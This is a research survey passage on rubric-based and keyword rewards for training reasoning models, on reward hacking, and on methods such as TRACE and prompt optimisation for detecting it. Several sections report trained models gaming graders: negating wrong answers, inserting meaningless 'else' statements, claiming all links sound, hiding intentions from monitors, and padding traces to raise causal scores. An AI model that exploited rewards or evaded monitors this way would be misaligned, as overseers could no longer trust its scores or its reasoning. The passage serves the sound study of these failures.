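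Rubric judges also give credit for content that isn't there, which *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls "Vacuous Credit". In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

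To measure how much such credit depends on content, they took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving general statements in place. As a control, they had it remove general statements and keep the required content.

| Judge | Credits kept without the required content | Credits kept without general statements |
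|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content a criterion required thus reduced GPT-4o-mini's credits by only about 11 points more than deleting filler did. The figures may understate how much these judges' decisions depend on content in general, because the responses came from training runs and some may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing to delete. But responses from training runs are the ones that matter for a training reward.

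### Making the judge look for evidence

In Fan and Yoon's fix, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three, so the judge's confidence that the response is satisfactory can't make up for missing content, and a wrong figure doesn't earn credit just for being present. A small model must also be able to answer multiple-choice questions about the case from the response alone. During training, the system rewords criteria that the judge reads too loosely, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

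On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, Fan and Yoon's method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. Much of that gain may be possible without a new rubric. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, came within two points of their method on PubMedQA for all three models, and slightly beat it in one comparison on the hard part of HealthBench. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on that test and by 2.6 on one for dental X-rays. All these figures come from single runs.

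In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and use a program for some of the checking that a judge would otherwise do. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the response and the program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't receive the correct value, so that value can't influence what it extracts. Neither this model nor the judge for the remaining criteria receives the image, because they might use it to work out the answer themselves.

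They audited this with 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The table shows how often the grader gave credit that it shouldn't have:

| Bad response | Full method | No program to check values | Grader sees the right value and the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

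Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% under every version, so testing only those responses would have missed the difference. Even with every precaution, nearly one in five adversarial responses earned undeserved credit. A program also can't check whether an analogy holds, though it can compare times or positions.

Yu and colleagues also mark some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of these gets no reward. Without this rule, a response could make up for failing an essential criterion by including enough extras, even if the judge scored every criterion correctly.

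### How the criteria add up

When the score is a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important point and make up the credit elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this explains much of the damage. In one of its cases, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply is 10,900 characters long and fails both criteria physicians wrote for the case, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text.

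ProRubric, the remedy proposed there, sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency, further tests, and where to send the patient. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If a group has three equally weighted criteria, a response that meets two earns two thirds of the credit under a sum and nothing under ProRubric. If the chances of meeting the criteria are independent, raising one of them increases the expected credit in proportion to the product of the others. When the others are 30% each, improving on an easy criterion adds 27% as much as it would under a sum (3 × 0.3 × 0.3). When they are 90% each, it adds 2.4 times as much, so the reward favours completing one group over meeting a few criteria in many. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the response makes a specified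 error, such as delaying urgent care.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how many points each reward changed by:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
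| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless rewording changed each reward by about one point, so changes that small mean little. An answer that drops its key advice and names one more item scores well above the original under the weighted sum. ProRubric gives it the same score as the original, which is better but does little to discourage the swap.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several rewards, running the training three times for each reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, which are the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on other physician-written criteria, never used in training, for whether the response gets the main decision right for the user.

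| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Combining the same criteria differently did help, with no change to their wording. But a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer crediting each criterion separately, and may not require all-or-nothing groups.

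The same criteria did much less harm when combined differently, which complicates Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it. ProRubric's failure clauses add some of the missing penalties, but its model still scored 17 points lower than the untrained one on appropriateness. Credit continues to add up across groups, and the model's answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

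The harm also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and other writing. Judges without a rubric were an unreliable reference, because the conclusion could depend on which judge was used. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%.

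### Changing the target during training

A rubric that stays the same gives the policy a fixed target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across prompts, so one habit can earn credit on all those prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all the outputs in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only on some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

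GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on separate tests. In the medical run with no criteria dropped, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the Sonnet score was 28.2% with no criteria dropped and 30.1% with half of them dropped. In science, the scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. The gains were smaller or mixed in some of the smaller models.

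Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. After its peak, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with it. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same with and without dropout, so a team that could afford the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much, could do about as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak. Dropout helps most when nobody can tell when to stop. It does nothing about faults that the rubric never mentions, because every selection from the rubric leaves them out.

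Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria are rewordings of each other and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight, and a model that exploits them still earns reward the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's outputs produced a lower score than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it concentrates the training pressure on whichever criteria the model is learning to exploit.

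### Rubrics for mathematical reasoning

Mang and colleagues have had the clearest success in grading the reasoning itself. After sorting solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning into six types, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each mathematics problem, aimed at these faults. A rubric might require the solution to check that it never divides by zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. They then trained a small model, the Rubric Reward Model, to read a whole solution with its rubric and score it from 0 to 10.

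They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with this score, and trained another copy with rewards for right answers only. To compare them, they sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution had both a right answer and sound working. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on answers reached 26.7% and the one trained on rubrics 62.6%. Miracle Steps, the unexplained jumps to a right expression, fell by 71%, and some other faults also became rarer:

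| Fault in solutions with right answers | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations whose conditions nobody checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers attribute the rise in the last row to more detailed working, which leaves more room for small errors. The solutions did get longer, but longer ones were somewhat less likely to be sound (correlation −0.24), so the model wasn't gaining verified solutions merely by writing more.

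This rubric reward may have avoided the trouble seen in medicine because its criteria target errors, and because the judge model gives one score to the whole solution, so a response can't earn a high score just by meeting many easy criteria. Nobody has tested either explanation on these problems, and 200 steps may be too few for a decline to appear.

The scorer is also unreliable. Its F1 for detecting unsound solutions was 0.69, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed. It doesn't change during training, so a policy trained for longer could learn which flaws the scorer misses. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the small model learned from, and decided which final solutions were sound. Human checks found that Gemini's verdicts were fairly accurate and didn't favour the rubric-trained model. But these checks can't show whether the rubrics helped or the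 small model simply learned from a much stronger one. Having Gemini score solutions without a rubric would show this, but Mang and colleagues didn't run that comparison because of its cost.

The method also depends on known answers. The team discarded every problem where Gemini's solution disagreed with the reference, since a model that gets a problem wrong is unlikely to write a good rubric for it. This filter can't be used on questions that have no reference answer, such as whether a doctor may break a patient's confidentiality.

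## Testing whether a score tracks reasoning quality

To find out whether a score measures good reasoning, a designer has to compare it with another standard, such as the accuracy of the final answers, expert ratings, or evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. Each of these standards misses something, and a score that agrees with all of them on ordinary traces can stop agreeing once a model trains on it. Companies that grade school essays by computer had much the same problem long before anyone trained a language model on a keyword reward.

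### What to compare the score with

Psychologists call the quality a test is meant to measure its construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that quality and nothing else. It can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by rewarding things outside it. The example scorer does both, since it doesn't check whether the reasons support the verdict and it gives points for the word "hope".

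Accuracy is the easiest standard to use where an answer key exists, but a score that tracks it perfectly can still miss differences in reasoning quality between equally accurate models. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate traces for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual grounding. Two models each solved 63.6% of the problems in MATH-500, but on the 10% of traces in which each model was most confident, one averaged 94.0 out of 100 for reasoning quality and the other 77.5.

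Expert ratings measure reasoning quality more directly, but they are slow, so researchers often check a judge model against people once and then rely on the judge. On 500 samples labelled by ten annotators, the judge that Pathak and colleagues used came within one point of the human rating 78% of the time. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, so the correlation of 0.73 between the judge's ratings and the human ratings is more informative. The judge was also given the right answer, so its ratings may partly reflect accuracy. Two measures of reasoning quality may also measure different things. Across all traces, the judge's ratings were almost unrelated to those of a process reward model, which scores single steps (a correlation of 0.15), though the two agreed much better on the most confident traces.

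Disagreement among experts also limits how well any score can correlate with their ratings. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.6, a score that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate with either expert's ratings at only √0.6, or about 0.77. Averaging the ratings of four such experts raises the maximum correlation to about 0.93.

That calculation treats disagreement as noise, which is wrong for many ethical questions. Some experts may think any exception to medical confidentiality destroys patients' trust, while others think the duty to warn plainly comes first. If half of them give a trace 5 and half give it 1, it averages 3, the same as a trace that everyone finds mediocre. It is better to keep the two groups' ratings separate, and to check whether the score favours one verdict by scoring equally careful arguments for each side. Experts who disagree about the verdict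 may still agree that a trace overlooked something, such as the fact that the woman can't protect herself from a threat she hasn't heard about.

Testing whether the trace affected the answer needs neither an answer key nor experts, but it doesn't show whether the effect was an improvement.

### The precedent of essay scoring

Ellis Batten Page, who developed computer grading of essays in the 1960s, openly relied on proxies. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) recounts that Page couldn't measure whether a student chose words aptly, so he suggested measuring the share of words not on a list of common ones. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, even though decorators can buy books by the foot.

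Later programs combine many such proxies. E-rater, made by the testing company ETS, uses features such as grammar errors, sentence variety, word length, and word rarity. A linear regression fitted to human-graded essays turns these features into a score.

Such programs did well when judged by their agreement with human graders. Mark Shermis, a researcher who favours them, told Wyoming Public Media (2012) that they matched human grades up to 85% of the time on shorter assignments, and less often on longer ones. Schools adopted them on a large scale. Jacobs (2018), in *More states rely on robo-graders for essay tests*, cites a report that a program from the company Pearson had graded about 34 million essays in a year.

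Perelman and three students then spent four weeks writing the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. A typical sentence is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The generator's essays got high scores from all four grading programs the team could access. Perelman submitted 38 of them to a practice website for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. E-rater gave 16 of them a 6, the top score, and 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. Shermis had once run the 271-word Gettysburg Address through an earlier program, which gave it 2s and 3s.

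An essay scorer can agree closely with human graders and still give high scores to nonsense. Students who write at length and use rare words usually write better, so scores based on these features agree with human grades on essays that students write in good faith. BABEL produces long essays with rare words, but without the writing ability that these features usually indicate.

In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, an ETS team (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave many of them lower scores, but these were still much higher than the essays deserved. The team then trained a classifier on e-rater's features, and it correctly sorted all 41,260 test essays into BABEL and genuine. Of 434,656 essays from real exams,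 it flagged fewer than 100, nearly all of which human graders had given the lowest mark or refused to score.

The classifier could do this because BABEL's essays were far outside the normal range. Their scores for vocabulary rarity, for example, didn't overlap with those of the genuine essays. The regression inside e-rater only adds up feature values, so it scores an abnormally rare vocabulary as an extremely good one.

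Perelman replied that the classifier solves a nonexistent problem, since students can't run BABEL in an exam hall. They can still memorise rare words and pad their essays, and he doubts that the classifier would detect this. Cahill and colleagues agree that it addresses only one strategy, and say that developers commonly block a trick after someone finds it. In *Robo grading student essays is garbage*, Ravitch (2018) quotes a Utah official's examples of this pattern. One student got a good score for a page filled with the letter "b", and others copied one good paragraph four times. The developers changed the program after each discovery.

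The companies also rely on people. When e-rater's score differs widely from a human grader's on an exam such as the GRE, ETS sends the essay to expert graders and usually discards the computer's score. In Marketplace's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020), an interviewee named Oranje says that every discrepancy is checked, and that a system this easy to game needs revisiting. These checks are a fair defence of computer grading on exams, but the defence doesn't apply to training, where a keyword scorer may grade millions of traces and each score changes the model before anyone has read the trace.

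One result from the exams resembles training against a score. According to Perelman, ETS researchers found that e-rater graded one type of GRE essay from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. The researchers suggested that the reason might be coaching schools, where students memorise long, well-formed passages that a person would recognise as slightly off topic. Average agreement across all test takers would hide this gap.

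### Running tests on the example scorer

The weakest test of a score is its correlation with expert ratings on ordinary traces. Suppose an expert rates six traces by an untrained model on the confidentiality question, from 1 to 5:

| Reflection words | Both sentiments | Analogy phrase | Example score | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | No | No | 0.13 | 3 |
| 0 | Yes | No | 0.30 | 2 |
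| 1 | No | Yes | 0.43 | 4 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0.57 | 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.57 | 4 |

The ratings are invented but plausible, since a model that thinks harder may well write "wait" more often. The correlation is 0.67, well above the 0.46 that AutoIC achieved with thousands of phrases on single paragraphs. But the sample contains nothing like trace B, so a designer pleased with this correlation would have no warning of such traces.

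A stronger test changes the traces on purpose. Trace C compared the patient's threat with an infection that doctors must report, and scored 0.43. This version keeps its markers and removes the argument:

> Wait, the question is about a doctor. It is similar to other questions about doctors. So the doctor may warn that person.

The next version keeps the argument and removes the markers:

> A doctor must keep what patients say private. But the law in many places makes doctors report certain infections to protect other people. A threat against a named person calls for the same treatment, because that person is in danger and does not know it. So the doctor may warn them.

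| Version of trace C | Argument | Markers | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 0.43 |
| Argument removed | No | Yes | 0.43 |
| Markers removed | Yes | No | 0 |

A valid score would fall in the second row and stay the same in the third. The example scorer does the opposite. Two edits are enough to show this, even though the correlation was high. An edit can change more than the designer intended, so someone who doesn't know the test's purpose should also rate the edited versions.

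Testing a score with only small edits can make it look more robust than it is. In an experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that this is only about ten words in a 200-word essay, a much smaller change than BABEL's, which replaced the whole text.

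The strongest test is to optimise against the score and then have experts rate the results. An easier approximation is to sample many traces from the untrained model and read the ones with the highest scores. If one trace in 1,000 resembles trace B, best-of-16 sampling will find one only 1.6% of the time, while best-of-1,000 sampling will find one 63% of the time. A small trial may therefore miss a flaw that a long training run would exploit.

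A real training run depends less on chance, but the designer can't keep using the correlation to assess it. Once every trace scores 1.0, the score no longer varies, so it can't correlate with anything. The designer instead has to compare expert ratings from before and after training. The comparison should be repeated as training continues, because the length reward that Kim and Seo tested seemed to help for more than 1,000 steps before the decline began.

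### Whether the trace matters to the answer

All these tests compare the score with someone's opinion of the text. The measure of causal importance that Yu and colleagues used, which cuts the trace off early, tests its connection to the answer instead. Its formula is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the answer's probability is 10% throughout the first half of a trace and 90% from then on. Each cut in the first half contributes 0.37 and each cut in the second half contributes 0, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 90% from the start, CIR is 0.

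A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then works out an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace is sufficient if the two answers match. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing. It would be even more lenient for yes-or-no questions, where answers often match by luck, but Yu and colleagues mostly chose puzzles with more possible answers.

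Training on right answers alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and causal importance on 19. Larger gains in accuracy tended to go with larger gains in sufficiency (correlation 0.57) but had no clear connection with causal importance (0.17). On tasks such as transforming a grid of numbers, the model's answers improved while its trace shrank to a vague plan.

A few good examples prevented much of this. The researchers picked eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had ended near zero, and taught the model to imitate o3-mini's explanations before reinforcement learning began:

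| Examples | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The measures also went up when the researchers added either one to the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could make its trace sufficient by copying the question into it, but the gains remained when the researchers used a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question.

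Both measures use the model's own answer, so a designer could apply them to the doctor's dilemma. Low causal importance would be harder to interpret there, because a model may be sure from the first token that the doctor should warn the woman and still write an excellent defence of that verdict, as a judge may when writing an opinion. The trace would then be a poor guide to how the model reached its verdict.

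### How early the reward is already secure

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) detect reward hacking by truncating reasoning traces. Their method, TRACE, is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. They cut a trace at several percentages of its length, make the model answer immediately, and plot the average reward at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under that curve. A model that relies on a loophole gets the reward almost immediately, so it scores higher than a model that needs its reasoning and gets little reward until late in the trace.

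The threshold comes from the model before training, on the assumption that it doesn't hack yet. The test flags a trained model that scores above the threshold on harder problems.

The team built loopholes to test the method. In mathematics, they disguised the right answer as a problem number in the prompt, or had the checker accept any negative number as correct. The models exploited both without mentioning it. One model, asked to count the ways of arranging seven books under certain rules, got 115,200 instead of 48 but still earned the reward by putting a minus sign in front of its answer. In programming, one loophole was a keyword reward that gave a solution full marks if it passed its tests or contained the word "else". Models learned to add pointless "else" statements.

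In one setup, with a model trained to use answers leaked in the prompt, TRACE detected cheating better than a large language model that read the traces for signs of it. In mathematics, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 score, while the language model levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE held about 0.6 and the language model stayed below 0.1. Trace length didn't help detect cheating, because it changed in similar ways in hacking and honest models. When only part of the training data had a leaked answer, a language model could also identify the loophole from outputs sorted by TRACE score.

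TRACE has trouble with several cases that matter for keyword rewards. With the "else" loophole, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, which left nothing to truncate. A model that keeps checking after it has found the answer also gets a high TRACE score, although it isn't cheating, and a reward for "wait" could encourage such checking. TRACE also assumes that the reward depends on the answer. If the scorer rewards words in the trace, a careful trace may earn its points as early as one without real reasoning. When a reward combines keywords with an answer check, a designer could apply TRACE to the answer check alone, to see whether the text containing the rewarded words helped the model reach the answer.

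### Using a prompt to expose the exploit

When training teaches a model an exploit, the exploit is hard to read from the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimise the model's instructions instead of its weights, so what is learned about the reward is written in plain language. They use a method called GEPA, in which one model attempts some tasks under a set of instructions, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same tasks, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting.

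They tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards. In the most relevant one, a model must link two words through a chain of common phrases, then list every reason why its own links might be invalid. The judge that scores the links also reads this self-criticism, and honest criticism makes it mark more links as invalid, so the model scores best by declaring every link sound. A designer who wants reflection could easily create such a reward by accident, because a judge that reads about a flaw may lower the score for it.

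Among models that hacked often, the optimised instructions described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning traces of models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers then had a language model delete the lines that described the exploit. The flawed reward fell, the true reward rose, and hacking became rarer. They checked the judges behind these results against two people, who agreed with the judges on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

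For the example scorer, the process might well produce an instruction such as "write 'wait' twice and 'reconsider' once, call the case good and bad, and say it is similar to others". That would add little, since anyone can read the word list. The audit should be more useful for a judge model or a mixture of rewards, where no one can tell in advance which text scores best. Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as the audit.

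Finding no exploit this way doesn't show that there isn't one. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions produced as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The rewriting models seemed to avoid proposing cheating until the researchers explicitly asked for it. The instructions may also omit a bad habit the model already has, since it would show that habit without being told to. All three exploits were simple enough to carry out without reasoning, and more complicated ones may be no easier to find in a prompt than in a trace.

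### Rewarding two features and holding back five

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the explanation that fits them best, as in medical diagnosis. Before rewarding anything, they listed seven features of such reasoning and judged each on how well it suited their training tasks and how easily a model could fake it. They judged backtracking and expressions of uncertainty easy to fake, since a model can invent a mistake to correct or hedge more. Both features are closely related to the reflection words that keyword scorers reward.

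The two chosen features are coverage and directionality. Coverage is the share of details in the question that the trace connects to its explanation. Directionality is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. A judge model scores both features, and the total reward is the average of coverage, directionality and a 1-or-0 check of the answer.

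Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training, from murder mysteries to debugging. Every model scored higher on every task when trained with the new reward than with a reward for right answers alone. The average improvement was 2.7 points over models trained with the right-answer reward and 7.4 points over the untrained models. The largest gain over the untrained models was 30.8 points, on the murder mysteries, but the new features added little there because rewarding right answers alone produced a gain of 30.0 points.

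For two of the models, they also tried each feature separately. The figures are average accuracy over the 11 tasks:

| Rewards | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.9% | 46.8% |
| Right answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Right answers and coverage | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answers and directionality | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| All three | 52.1% | 54.1% |

Either feature alone added at most half a point, but together they added 2.2 and 3.5 points. They may work mainly in combination, or luck in the training runs may explain part of the difference. Oddly, the four models also scored only 44.75% to 50.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is no better than random guessing. Models that score this low may often fail to give a valid answer, in which case some of the gains could come from finishing answers in the right format.

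The five features that the researchers did not reward served as a check on the reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in training, assessed the traces of the DeepSeek model. The last five rows give the average number of instances per trace:

| Feature | Rewarded? | Untrained | Right answers only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Directionality | Yes | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
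| Exploring rival explanations | No | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out a rival with a reason | No | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Backtracking | No | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Appeals to what is typical | No | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | No | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Salimi and colleagues mainly conclude from this table that the training improved reasoning in general, since features that earned no reward improved too. This would be good evidence if the unrewarded features were independent of the rewarded ones, but they probably are not.

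Trace length is the most obvious factor the five counts could share. The counts are not divided by length, and a model that has to account for every detail will probably write more. If its traces were a third longer than those of the model trained on right answers, with the same density of every feature, its counts would be 1.55 for exploring rivals, 1.29 for ruling them out and 0.71 for appealing to what is typical. The actual counts are 1.53, 1.29 and 0.72.

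The definitions also overlap. "Usually, this symptom indicates an infection" could count both as an expression of uncertainty and as an appeal to what is typical. Two of them conflict. The judge's instructions credit a trace for ruling out a rival explanation by arguing that if it were true, something else would have happened, but a trace loses marks for directionality if it argues from an assumed explanation to what it predicts. Scientists routinely test hypotheses that way, so a low directionality score may not indicate a fault in the reasoning.

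Using a different judge model removes some shared errors but not all. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the same panel of judges preferred the trained model when given the rubric and the original model when not, so the judging criteria can matter more than the choice of judges. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and call for human evaluation. Their accuracy figures, which come from exact answers, are much better evidence for their method than the counts.

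### Watching a feature and rewarding it

A feature is worth monitoring if it tends to appear for the same reason as the quality it is meant to indicate. In the trained version of OLMo-3 that Kou and colleagues studied, "wait" was some evidence of a recent mistake, and nobody had rewarded the word. Rewarding it would make the model more likely to write it after correct steps too. Once "wait" followed correct steps as often as mistakes, it would no longer be evidence of a mistake. The flags in the base-rate example lost their value in the same way.

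Wang and colleagues expect the same of TRACE. They predict that if training penalised traces with a high TRACE score, the model would learn to hack in a way that shows only after the full trace. They did not test this, but they cite an earlier finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues that models learn to hide their intentions when a monitor's assessment of their reasoning becomes part of the reward.

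Causal importance and sufficiency stayed useful when Yu and colleagues rewarded them, so rewarding a feature doesn't always destroy its value. This seems to depend on whether the feature is easier to fake than to have. Writing "wait" is far easier than finding a mistake. An answer's dependence on the trace is harder to fake, but it can be done. In the earlier calculation, a trace that settled the answer halfway through had a causal importance of 0.18. Putting an equal length of filler before it would keep the answer open for longer and raise this to 0.28 without improving the reasoning, and a model under enough pressure might discover this.

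The safest course is to keep some measures out of the reward, and to choose ones that don't share the reward's judge, wording or sensitivity to length. Even then, a designer who trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a held-back measure has begun to optimise for that measure. This optimisation is far weaker than training, but the chosen model's score will still tend to be too high, so the model needs a fresh check by people who had no part in choosing it.
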